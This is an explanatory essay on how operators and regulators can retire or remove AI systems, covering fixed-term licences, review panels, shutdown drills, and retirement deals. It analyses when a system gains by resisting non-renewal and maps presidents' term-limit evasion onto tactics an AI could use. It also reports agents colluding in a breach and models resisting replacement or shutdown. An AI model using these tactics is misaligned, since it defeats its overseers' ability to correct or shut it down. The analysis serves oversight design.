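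Fixed terms also stop agents that nobody supervises, such as one left behind when a start-up goes bankrupt or a hobbyist loses interest. If two directors cannot agree on whether an agent is safe, it stops when its term ends, whereas it would keep running if shutdown depended on a trigger.

A term also limits how long a mistake can last. If an agent develops a fault at a random moment in a 100-day term, it runs for another 50 days on average before someone has to decide whether to renew it. That is far too slow if the agent is breaking into another company's systems, so fixed terms can only supplement triggers.

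Fixed terms will sometimes stop useful systems by accident. Websites go offline when their operators forget to renew a security certificate, and an agent would stop in the same way if its term lapsed over a holiday weekend. In a hospital, a lapse could easily do more harm than letting the agent run for another term without review, so the operator would need a fallback ready before the expiry date.

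A rented server already runs on a kind of fixed term, because the host shuts it down when nobody pays. But an agent that controls its own compute and has a wallet can renew the rental itself. A fixed term limits such an agent only if renewal depends on something the agent cannot supply.

### Licences that run out

A licence that the processor checks could enforce a fixed term. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre describes a method called metered inference or training, in which a "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, licenses a limited amount of computation. The governor could measure this amount in time, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). When it runs out, the user needs new permission. If the amounts are small, the governor has to renew the licence almost continuously and can turn a model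 off by not renewing it.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out how a chip could do this with changes to its firmware, the built-in software that controls it:

1. A regulator writes a licence stating how much work a chip may do, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key so that the chip can tell it is genuine.
2. When the chip starts, it verifies its own firmware and then looks in its permanent memory for a valid, unused licence.
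3. If it finds one, it runs normally and keeps count of the work it has done.
4. When it has used up the allowance, it looks for another licence, and halts if there is none.

If the licence counts operations, an agent could postpone its own expiry by working slowly, since an allowance that lasts 100 days at full speed lasts 1,000 days at a tenth of the speed. The firmware design instead uses clock cycles, which every AI chip can already count. Cycle counts follow time more closely, though they presumably stop while the chip is off. A chip may also have several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering.

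A chip that stores several licences can keep working when a renewal is late, but a regulator that has issued ten weekly licences and refuses an eleventh may wait ten weeks for the chip to stop. Licensing only a few minutes of work at a time avoids this delay, but a broken connection to the issuer would then soon stop legitimate work. An attacker could also cause an outage by blocking renewals, without gaining the authority to order a shutdown.

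Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signatures from N of M governors. The two numbers determine how many governors have to refuse before the chip stops:

refusals needed = M − N + 1

If renewal requires signatures from three of the five governors, any three can stop the system by refusing to sign, and an agent would need three keys to forge its own renewal. If all five had to sign, one governor could stop the system alone, but could also extort every user by threatening not to sign.

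*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licences as temporary passwords and says that a chip without one could either shut down or keep working at reduced capacity. Either outcome makes stolen or smuggled chips less valuable, which is one purpose of the licences. But an agent on a slowed chip is still running, so reduced capacity is not enough to remove it.

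Some of the necessary technology already exists. Aguirre points out that Apple can remotely lock a lost device, and that Intel and IBM sell data-centre hardware with capacity they can unlock later. He believes the relevant AI chips already have the hardware needed for a first version. The 2024 design was also meant to be something manufacturers could deploy within a year, if possible by updating chips they had already sold. But these are proposals, and in 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into AI chips their lowest grade for readiness. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), manufacturers would probably add such licensing only if a law or treaty required it, and tamper-resistant hardware would be more robust but take longer to develop and deploy.

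Even a perfect licence of this kind applies to a chip, not an agent. The chip runs whatever its user loads, so to remove one agent, a regulator must know which chips it uses, and the agent must have no unlicensed chips to move to. An operator who retains control of the cloud account can get a similar result today without special chips. A small program outside the agent's reach could close the account on a set date unless a named employee had approved another term.

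### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, suggested building a moderately superhuman AI to keep order for a fixed term. Its goals would include a mandate to hand over its power to a smarter AI within 200 years. It would control far more than its own compute, including worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Goertzel feared that people would use advancing technology to do great damage, or would create AI far beyond human intelligence (an event often called the Singularity) before they understood how to do it well.

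Goertzel calls the number 200 somewhat arbitrary. The abstract of his journal article on the idea, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), gives no number. In the abstract, the Nanny would either prevent the Singularity forever or delay it until humanity better understood how to bring it about. The first option has no term, and the second depends on a condition that somebody would have to judge.

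Even the 200-year version differs from a term that ends unless renewed. Nobody outside the Nanny could enforce the deadline, since the Nanny would control the robots. Its power would also pass to another AI. It is unclear where that AI would come from, because the Nanny would also be required to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals.

Goertzel therefore has to rely on the Nanny wanting to leave. He gives it a strong inhibition against changing its goals. Some people expect it to become a dictator, and he replies that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. He also argues that Omohundro's case for self-preservation applies mainly to an AI that competes with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. But a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down even without rivals, because it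 can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The Nanny is also supposed to help abolish disease and scarcity. If that work were unfinished in year 200, whether the Nanny stepped down would depend on how it weighed the work against the deadline.

LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a superintelligent AI safe. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is much easier because it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. He may be right, but the Nanny would still need the right goals from the start, and he concedes that nobody can specify them precisely. He proposes making the Nanny open to suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals, but it could misunderstand those suggestions too.

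### Renewal against resistance

Suppose that a system values running time and nothing else, and that its term is about to end. If it cooperates, it gets another term of T days with probability q. If it resists, it gives up any chance of renewal but gains H days with probability p. It does better by resisting when

p × H > q × T

Suppose a renewed term lasts 100 days (T), and resistance has a 1% chance (p) of gaining the system 1,000 days (H). Resistance then yields 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 days on average, while cooperation yields 100q days, where q is the chance of renewal. Resistance therefore yields more days on average when q is below 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a system can have a reason to resist even if it expects to fail 99 times out of 100.

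If the operator announces that it will not renew the term, q is zero. Cooperation is then worth nothing to the system, and any chance of success makes resistance worthwhile unless resisting has drawbacks of its own. A limit of five terms has the same effect from the start of the fifth.

A longer term may discourage resistance because the system has more to lose, but it also gives the system more time to prepare, for example by collecting passwords. The table shows the chance of renewal below which the system does better by resisting, first if p stays at 1% and then if p grows in proportion to the term.

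| Length of term | Threshold if p stays at 1% | Threshold if p grows with the term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100% | 10% (p = 0.1%) |
| 30 days | 33% | 10% (p = 0.3%) |
| 100 days | 10% | 10% (p = 1%) |
| 1,000 days | 1% | 10% (p = 10%) |

In the last column, a longer term has no benefit and only makes the operator's inspections less frequent. Short terms also look better if the system expects a series of renewals. If each renewal has probability q, the system's expected future running time is qT ÷ (1 − q). With p at 1%, a 10-day term then discourages resistance once q is above 50%, whereas renewal had to be certain when only one was counted.

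Suppose the operator gives notice of non-renewal with R days left, and stops the system at once if it catches an attempt to resist. The system can accept its R days, or resist for a probability p of getting R + H days. It prefers to resist when R is less than pH ÷ (1 − p), which is about 10 days in the example. With 30 days left, it has too much to lose, so it waits. Over the last 10 days it has less and less to lose, so the operator should expect resistance then. A long notice period doesn't remove those last 10 days, and it gives the system more time to prepare unnoticed.

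An operator could instead keep its decision from the system until cut-off, so that the system never knows that q is zero. Companies sometimes close departing administrators' accounts before telling them they are being let go. Such secrecy is hard to maintain when the system can read the company's email or see that somebody has ordered servers for its successor. It also conflicts with giving customers time to prepare.

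It may be better to reduce the agent's permissions first, then announce the decision, then stop the agent on the scheduled date. If the restrictions cut p, the chance that resistance succeeds, from 1% to 0.01%, trying to resist gains the agent only a tenth of a day on average, and even a small expected loss from trying outweighs that. The retirement terms an operator offers could give the agent another reason to cooperate.

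All of this assumes that the system values running time. If it doesn't, both T and H are worth nothing to it, and the announcement changes nothing. Thornley's same-length preferences are meant to produce a system that doesn't value running time. An operator can get part of the benefit with an ordinary agent by assigning it work that finishes before its term ends. An agent that wants only to process March's invoices gains little from running in April if the invoices are done or it expects someone else to finish them.

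### Evidence from presidents and governors

Presidents also face fixed terms, and some try to stay past them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers every case from 2000 to August 2018 in which a president's final permitted term was due to expire. There were 234 such cases in 106 countries. Presidents tried to get around the limit in 60 of them, or about 26%, and 67% of those attempts succeeded. The share given in the paper is higher, at a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms, and about half outside the strongest democracies.

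None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. The presidents worked through the rules, and most of their methods have a plausible counterpart for an AI system:

| Method | Attempts | Success rate | What an AI system might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% | Get its operator to change the renewal rules |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% | Persuade reviewers that the limit does not apply |
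| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% | Influence its successor, or keep access through it |
| Adopt a new constitution that resets the count | 5 | 100% | Argue that an updated version begins a new first term |
| Delay elections | 3 | 100% | Argue that this is a bad time to stop |

An operator has to protect the renewal process as well as the off switch. For example, it should decide in advance whether an update restarts the term, and it should keep the system from writing the report its renewal depends on.

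The 67% success rate overstates a typical president's chance of success, because presidents who expected to fail probably didn't try. Still, the other terms expired without an attempt even though q was zero. Most of those presidents presumably had a reason to leave that the calculation omits, such as respect for the law or plans for life after office. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians comply more readily with term limits that let them return to office later. In the calculation, the hope of returning gives cooperation some value even when q is zero.

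Fixed terms may also change how an incumbent behaves before leaving. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared US governors who could run again with those who could not, from 1950 to 1986. A binding term limit changed taxes and spending when the governor was a Democrat, and state income was lower in those final terms. When Besley and Case repeated the analysis in 2003 with data into the mid-1990s, the effect had gradually disappeared.

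*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) offers an explanation. Over those decades many states replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit, so more of the governors in their last term had been re-elected. The paper uses 14 of these states to separate the effect of being able to run again from the effect of having been re-elected. Among first-term governors, those who could run again spent about 5% less per person than those who could not, which suggests that the prospect of re-election made them more careful. Among governors who could not run again, those in a second term spent about 4% less than those in a first. Voters had removed some of the worse governors, and those who remained had more experience, but the study cannot separate these two causes.

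This supports having a real renewal decision as well as an expiry date. In these data, choosing whom to keep (together with experience) mattered about as much as giving incumbents a reason to behave. But stronger incentives can make it harder to choose well. Smart and Sturm's *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* presents a model in which term limits make office less valuable, so politicians act more on their true preferences and voters can more easily identify the bad ones. An AI system that values renewal highly likewise has more reason to hide its faults until after the review, so the large qT that discourages open resistance may also make reviews less informative.

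The analogy has limits. Politicians sought office, so they are unusually likely to want to keep it, while an AI system may not care how long it runs. Low taxes are also a debatable measure of good government, and governors who spent more in their last term still left on time. An AI system could also start a second copy of itself in another country, which no president can do. The studies are most useful for understanding how a system that wanted to stay might try to do so, and they provide little evidence about how many systems would want to.

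### When renewal becomes routine

Critics object that a company will soon renew its agents without reviewing them. Presidents' attempts to stay past their term limits give this objection some support. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts helped the president stay in 30% of the successful attempts, and Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to stop an attempt. Popular resistance defeated most of the failed attempts, but an operator cannot count on the public to protest the renewal of an agent that processes invoices.

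If every renewal is automatic, a fixed term loses most of its value. It still stops agents whose operator has gone bankrupt or forgotten them, as long as the automatic renewal stops too, but it no longer prompts anyone to check the agents still in use for faults.

Part of the problem is the number of renewals. A company with 500 agents on 100-day terms has five renewals a day, which a small team can examine. With one-hour licences, it would have 12,000 a day and would have to automate them. It can combine the two by having a program renew each agent's one-hour licence only while a 100-day term approved by a person is in force. The staff then make five decisions a day, and if they refuse a renewal, the agent stops within an hour of its term ending.

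If renewal takes only a click, reviewers will tend to approve it without much thought. The operator could instead require a fresh test of the agent and a short written reason for keeping it, and treat a missed deadline as a refusal. It could also let randomly chosen agents lapse for a day, which would show whether the fallback works and remind everyone that renewal is not guaranteed. People whose bonuses depend on the agent should not decide whether to renew it, though it may be hard to find anyone else who understands what it does.

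A high renewal rate does not by itself prove that reviewers have stopped examining the files. If one agent in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer renews the other 999. To test the reviews, the operator could occasionally include a file describing an agent with a serious fault, without telling the reviewers, and see whether anyone refuses to renew the agent.

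## Independent review of removal decisions

When a removal trigger is met or a system's term expires, someone still has to judge whether to remove the system, and the people who know it best usually earn money from it. Independent review gives that judgement to a body that neither builds the system nor depends on it. The body may also check whether the operator is able to remove the system.

### Why the owner should not decide alone

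Few people would let an AI system decide whether it should be removed. A system that values continuing to run has a stake in the decision, and one that doesn't can still misjudge itself. If a fault has distorted a system's understanding of its job, it will probably also distort the system's assessment of how well it is doing that job.

A company that sells an AI system has a reason to keep it running, because the company would lose revenue by stopping it and might have to admit to customers that something was wrong. But if the company faces a lawsuit over what the system did, it might want to delete the system too quickly, along with the logs and weights that would serve as evidence. An outside body can order the company to stop the system and keep the evidence.

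Independent reviewers have biases too. They may lean toward shutdown, because an official could lose her job for leaving a dangerous system running, while few people will blame her for stopping a harmless one. They also know less about the system than the company does and may not notice how many people rely on it. But their mistakes tend to differ from the company's, so an argument between the two should bring out evidence that one side might have ignored.

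### Three tasks of a reviewer

A reviewer might verify that the shutdown mechanism works, decide whether to remove a system, or hear an appeal after a removal. A single body that did all of this would often be judging its own work. If it had certified an off switch that later failed, for example, it would have a reason to play down the failure. For an agent that runs a company's cluster, the tasks might be divided like this:

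| Task | Access | Expertise | Quorum | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the shutdown mechanism | Live systems, the host's records and permission to run tests | Engineers who know how to break such mechanisms | One qualified team | Before the agent starts work, then regularly and after major updates |
| Decide on removal | Original logs, the verifier's findings and a list of who relies on the agent | Computer security, law and the agent's line of work | Three votes out of five | A few days, with the agent paused |
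| Hear appeals | Everything the deciding panel saw, plus new evidence | Law, with separate technical advisers | Three people who took no part in the decision | Days for a first answer, weeks for a full one |

Reviewers need the deepest access when verifying that a mechanism works, because a company can easily describe one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving independent auditors the same access as employees, according to The Indian Express (2026). One team is enough for this task because a committee's agreement doesn't change whether a test failed.

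Somebody also has to verify that a removal happened. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), describes two cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete models developed from people's photographs or biometric data. Both orders relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied. Outsiders can't easily confirm a deletion, because anyone with access can copy weights quickly. Perez suggests that an agency with continuing supervision could learn to verify deletions, whereas a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise to do so.

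The decision on removal takes more judgement, so it makes sense to have several people vote. If five reviewers each independently reach the right answer 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. But if all five rely on the same flawed company report, they may do no better than a single reviewer, so they need to see the original logs.

People who did not make the removal decision should hear the appeal. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models shows the need for independent review, because no federal AI law gave an independent body the job of weighing the two sides' arguments. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already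 known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method.

An appeal body could also specify what would make a restart acceptable, but existing rules offer little guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

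### Pausing before the vote

An emergency pause should not wait for independent review, because a fast agent can take thousands of actions in the day it might take to convene five reviewers. Aviation regulators already ground aircraft on preliminary evidence, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes.

One person on duty should be able to pause the agent, and everyone should know who that person is. When anyone may stop a machine, each person can assume that someone else will. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man became trapped in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

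The pause also needs a time limit. Reviewers might have three days to end it, extend it or order removal, and the procedure has to specify what happens if they miss the deadline. Letting the agent resume may be fine after a weak alarm, such as a gap in the logs, but not if the agent has already broken into another company's systems.

### California's executive order

On 18 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an executive order that may lead to a law on emergency shutdowns. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. The new order does not require a shutoff either, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out. It gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths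 News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the changes they had to consider:

- Companies that build the most powerful models would have an independent verification organisation on site, which would carry out regular audits.
- The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that these companies file would need verification to standards that such an organisation considers adequate.
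- The most powerful models would have an emergency shutoff, and an independent verification organisation would keep checking that it works.
- Companies would have to report loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach as critical safety incidents.

Five days later, Newsom named four advisers, described in Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and later became the White House's first Chief Digital Officer. Gillian Hadfield teaches at Johns Hopkins University and works on AI alignment. Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the US AI Safety Institute. Goldman called the question of who verifies a company's safety claims one of the hardest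 in the field.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. Its proposals would divide review among different bodies, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Licensed verification organisations would turn state standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

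Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their own models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

This plan improves on the federal bill by letting officials order a shutdown before an incident happens and by having a court hear the first challenge. But officials would have to lift the order once the danger was no longer imminent, so it would be closer to a pause than a removal. The company would presumably still decide whether to retire the system for good.

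The recommendations have no legal force yet. On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation, which he wants lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could use the shutdown power when a developer cannot or will not contain its system. If the legislature does not act in time, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

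Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on a registry of auditors. For some months, California might therefore have the power to order a shutdown but no licensed body to check whether companies can carry it out.

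### Stand-down drills

An organisation can check whether an AI agent will stop when told to by running a stand-down drill. It orders the agent to stop, then confirms that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an organisation should not give agents access to its systems until it is sure they will obey such an order.

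The drill has to check both that the agent has stopped and that its access has been revoked. The model may reply that it has stopped while the harness, the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools, keeps a tool running. An idle agent whose passwords still work could start again later.

For a cluster agent, a drill might go like this:

1. The verifier lists the agent's machines, credentials and jobs from the host's records, without relying on the agent's own list.
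2. Somebody gives the order in the middle of ordinary work, without warning the agent.
3. The verifier tries each credential and watches for new activity, including any job scheduled for later that week.
4. The operator records how long everything took, repairs what failed and only then restores access.

Agents that work together need to do the drill together. In the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Homeland Security Newswire concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss what they are able to do as a group.

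A few successful drills are weak evidence that a mechanism works. One that fails 5% of the time will pass 20 drills in a row about 36% of the time, but 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. This supports California's idea of continuing verification, especially since an update can break a mechanism that used to work. Even a hundred drills show little about an emergency if the agent can recognise a drill and behaves better during it. Unannounced drills on live systems are more realistic, but they interrupt real work.

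### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez studied how often people stop harmful AI systems and what is missing when they don't. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop his rules, he had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed beforehand, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows.

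| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| Somebody could have stopped it but did not | 340 | 28% |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the authority to stop the system or require a stop | 506 | 42% |
| The technology to stop it did not exist | 126 | 10% |

Financial Express, reporting on a September version of the paper, wrote that roughly 80% of the incidents had "no usable stop". According to the October version, no stop occurred in 80% of the incidents, but one was available in 340 of those cases. The widely reported claim that legal authority was the missing element four times out of five refers to the other 632 cases, where no stop was available. Legal authority was the missing element in 506 of them.

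Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It influenced bail and sentencing for years despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias, because no institution was responsible for suspending it. In most of the 241 cases where a system was stopped, a company, agency, court or service provider stopped it. Cutoffs built into the system were responsible in only 32.

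The overall figures are misleading for agents that control their own compute. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with limited supervision. Among the 35 agentic systems without an available stop, authority was missing in only five cases and technology in the other 30, which include 15 vehicles, eight robots and just six software agents. The data also predate the Hugging Face breach. They are a good reason to give somebody authority over software like COMPAS, but for agents they suggest, on thin evidence, that people first need to build a working stop mechanism.

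The classification itself has some weaknesses. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For feasibility it was 0.32, which implies that the models would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was only about a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement. There is no kappa for the finer judgement of whether authority or technology was missing.

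That choice also depends heavily, as Perez acknowledges, on the rule for classifying deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. Perez treats these cases as legal gaps because the law lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main gap is the lack of reliable screening software would call many of them technical. Informational harms alone account for 236 of the 506 legal cases, and reclassifying 190 of the 506 as technical would make the two causes tie.

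What counts as a stop is also debatable. When a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a small child, Perez records no stop, because the harm was already complete. But he records a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Counting more withdrawals as stops would lower the 80% figure, while Perez calculates that settling the disputed cases the other way would raise it to about 86%. His main results still hold when he counts only the incidents on which both models agreed.

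Authority is also of limited use if no operator can receive the order, as with an agent that rents its own server. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent legal registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company and allow its legal authority to be revoked. Organisations would admit only registered agents. Revocation could therefore cut an agent off from law-abiding customers and hosts, though it would not switch off the server.

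### Judging a more capable system

All of this assumes that reviewers can understand the evidence. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always relied on "cognitive comparability", the assumption that the people who govern and those they govern think in similar enough ways to assess each other. Rost then imagines giving limited governing power to an AI far more capable than any human, and asks whether the arrangement could meet six conditions:

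- Legitimacy: the AI's authority has a justification that people can accept.
- Accountability: people can see its reasons, demand explanations and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: human institutions can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: people can contest what it does, so it has no unchecked power over them, even power it never uses.
- Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government cannot do the job.
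- Institutional resilience: the arrangement does not decay or fall under the control of special interests.

Rost finds structural failures on four of the six conditions and thinks better institutional design could address two of them. The other two would need new political theory. Legitimacy fails because citizens cannot endorse reasons they are unable to follow, and non-domination fails because people permanently less capable than the AI may never have effective control over it.

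Rost's AI governs people, but the same difficulty arises when a removal panel judges an AI, because delegating power to anyone works only if those who delegate it can monitor the results and take it back. An AI that understands its reviewers much better than they understand it could influence which problems they notice.

More reviewers might not help. If the system is so hard to understand that each of five reviewers is right only 40% of the time, instead of 80%, the majority is right 32% of the time. With eleven reviewers, this falls to 25%. Rost finds a similar pattern in institutions, where safeguards that work independently when the gap in ability is modest tend to fail together when it is extreme.

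Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by judging only what they can observe. Rost's condition for corrigibility is that the body with the power to override an AI must have the abilities needed to use that power. Anyone can count the servers on a host's bill, even if a very clever agent rented them. Hugging Face's security team, helped by agents of its own, stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. But simple limits, like precise triggers, miss dangers that nobody listed, and reviewers who cannot judge why a system exceeded a limit will remove some harmless systems.

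They could also judge the system by its record. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can accept an authority whose reasoning they don't follow if it reliably helps them do what they already have reason to do. A panel can check whether an agent paid last month's invoices correctly, but checking advice whose results take ten years to appear is much harder. A good record also does not rule out a fault that has not appeared yet.

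A panel could hire one team of experts to argue for removal and another to argue against it. Each team has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the panel needs to understand only the points in dispute. This works as long as at least one team can find the flaw in the other's argument. If the system is far more capable than both teams, they may argue about the wrong issue.

Other AI systems could help the reviewers. Rost notes research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models. But the reviewers would then depend on an assistant that they also cannot fully judge. For example, Perez re-examined 24 deliberately difficult incidents that two models from rival companies had classified the same way, and he changed the classification of five. An AI reviewer may not be neutral either, since Financial Express reports experiments in which some models interfered with another agent's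 shutdown.

A panel that can't work without a particular commercial model can't independently decide whether to remove that model. It could reduce this problem by using assistants from several developers, planting known faults to test whether the assistants find them, and keeping some simple checks that people can do by hand.

The system isn't entitled to decide, even if it understands the case better than the panel does. Knowing more does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, and the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". The decision therefore belongs to the panel, although the panel could still decide badly.

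### Capture

Reviewers can also become too close to the companies they review. Rif Saurous, of the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies to keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's advisers want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies hire them. Assigned auditors have less reason to please a company, though they may still hope to work there.

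A ballot initiative proposed in California would create a state AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members who have specified expertise, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* explains that the commission could issue emergency orders, carry out audits and certify independent evaluators, and that registration fees and annual charges would fund it. Compulsory charges are safer than negotiated fees because a company cannot withhold them from a strict reviewer. But the commission would both choose the evaluators and act on their findings, so it might be slow to admit that it had certified a bad one.

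Politicians can capture a reviewer as well. A governor who appoints the panel could press it to shut down a company that funds his opponents, or to spare one that employs many voters. Rost repeats the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. Giving members long, staggered terms, publishing the panel's reasons and allowing appeals to a court would make such pressure harder to apply, though a court also has to rely on experts from the same small field.

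### Hearing the system

The system may have information that nobody else has. For example, an agent that rented too many servers might cite an email in which a manager asked for them, and the reviewers could then find the email and avoid a mistaken removal. This testimony would be about facts, unlike a pre-retirement interview about a model's preferences.

A capable system might mislead reviewers or keep raising new points to delay their decision. Reviewers could therefore ask it for one short written statement and keep to their original deadline. If the system is already paused, they could take the statement from a copy without network access. They should not count the statement as a vote, and should check it against records the system could not have altered. They could disregard any claims they cannot confirm independently.

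## Offering the system terms for its retirement

An agent can often make its own removal easier. It may know where its copies are running, hold the only key to its wallet, or understand unfinished work that nobody else does. An operator who offers the agent nothing can only hope that it will help. Some people would instead offer it terms, meaning something it values in return for cooperating, so that it loses less from its removal and has less reason to resist.

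Retirement terms give a system a reason to cooperate even when it wants only running time and knows that its operator will not renew its term. Suppose the system loses the terms if it resists, values them as much as V more days of running, and believes with probability c that the operator will deliver them. It does better by cooperating when c × V exceeds the number of days it expects to gain by resisting. If it expects to gain 10 days, as in the earlier example of renewal, terms worth 20 days are enough if it thinks the operator will probably keep its word. If it puts that chance at 10%, the terms must be worth more than 100 days. An operator can therefore improve its offer by becoming more trustworthy as well as by offering better terms.

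### Safety and welfare

One reason to offer terms is human safety. This reason applies as long as the system acts as if it had preferences. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, told Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) that inner experience doesn't matter if the system responds to incentives. The other reason is the system's welfare, since retirement might harm it if it has experiences or interests that matter morally.

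The safety and welfare reasons for offering terms can lead to different policies. If only safety matters, an operator owes nothing to a harmless chatbot, and training a system not to mind retirement would be as good as compensating it. If welfare matters, a harmless system has as strong a claim to compensation as a dangerous one, and training away its objections might itself be wrong.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that safety is the more practical basis for AI rights. People can observe how a system behaves but not whether it is conscious. They also have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows, so rights that also benefit humans should be easier to pass into law.

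### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic appeals to both reasons. In fictional tests, some of its Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also thinks, more speculatively, that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, it made these promises:

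- It will keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.
- When it phases out a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences the model expresses about future models.
- It will keep the transcripts, together with its own analysis, in a report stored alongside the weights.

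Anthropic did not promise to act on the preferences models express in these interviews. It first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was generally neutral about its retirement. The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a particular model. The company then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page.

The company calls keeping weights a small and low-cost step. It may reduce a system's resistance to retirement if the system's goal is to run again, but not if its goal is to finish this month's invoices.

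### Claude Opus 3

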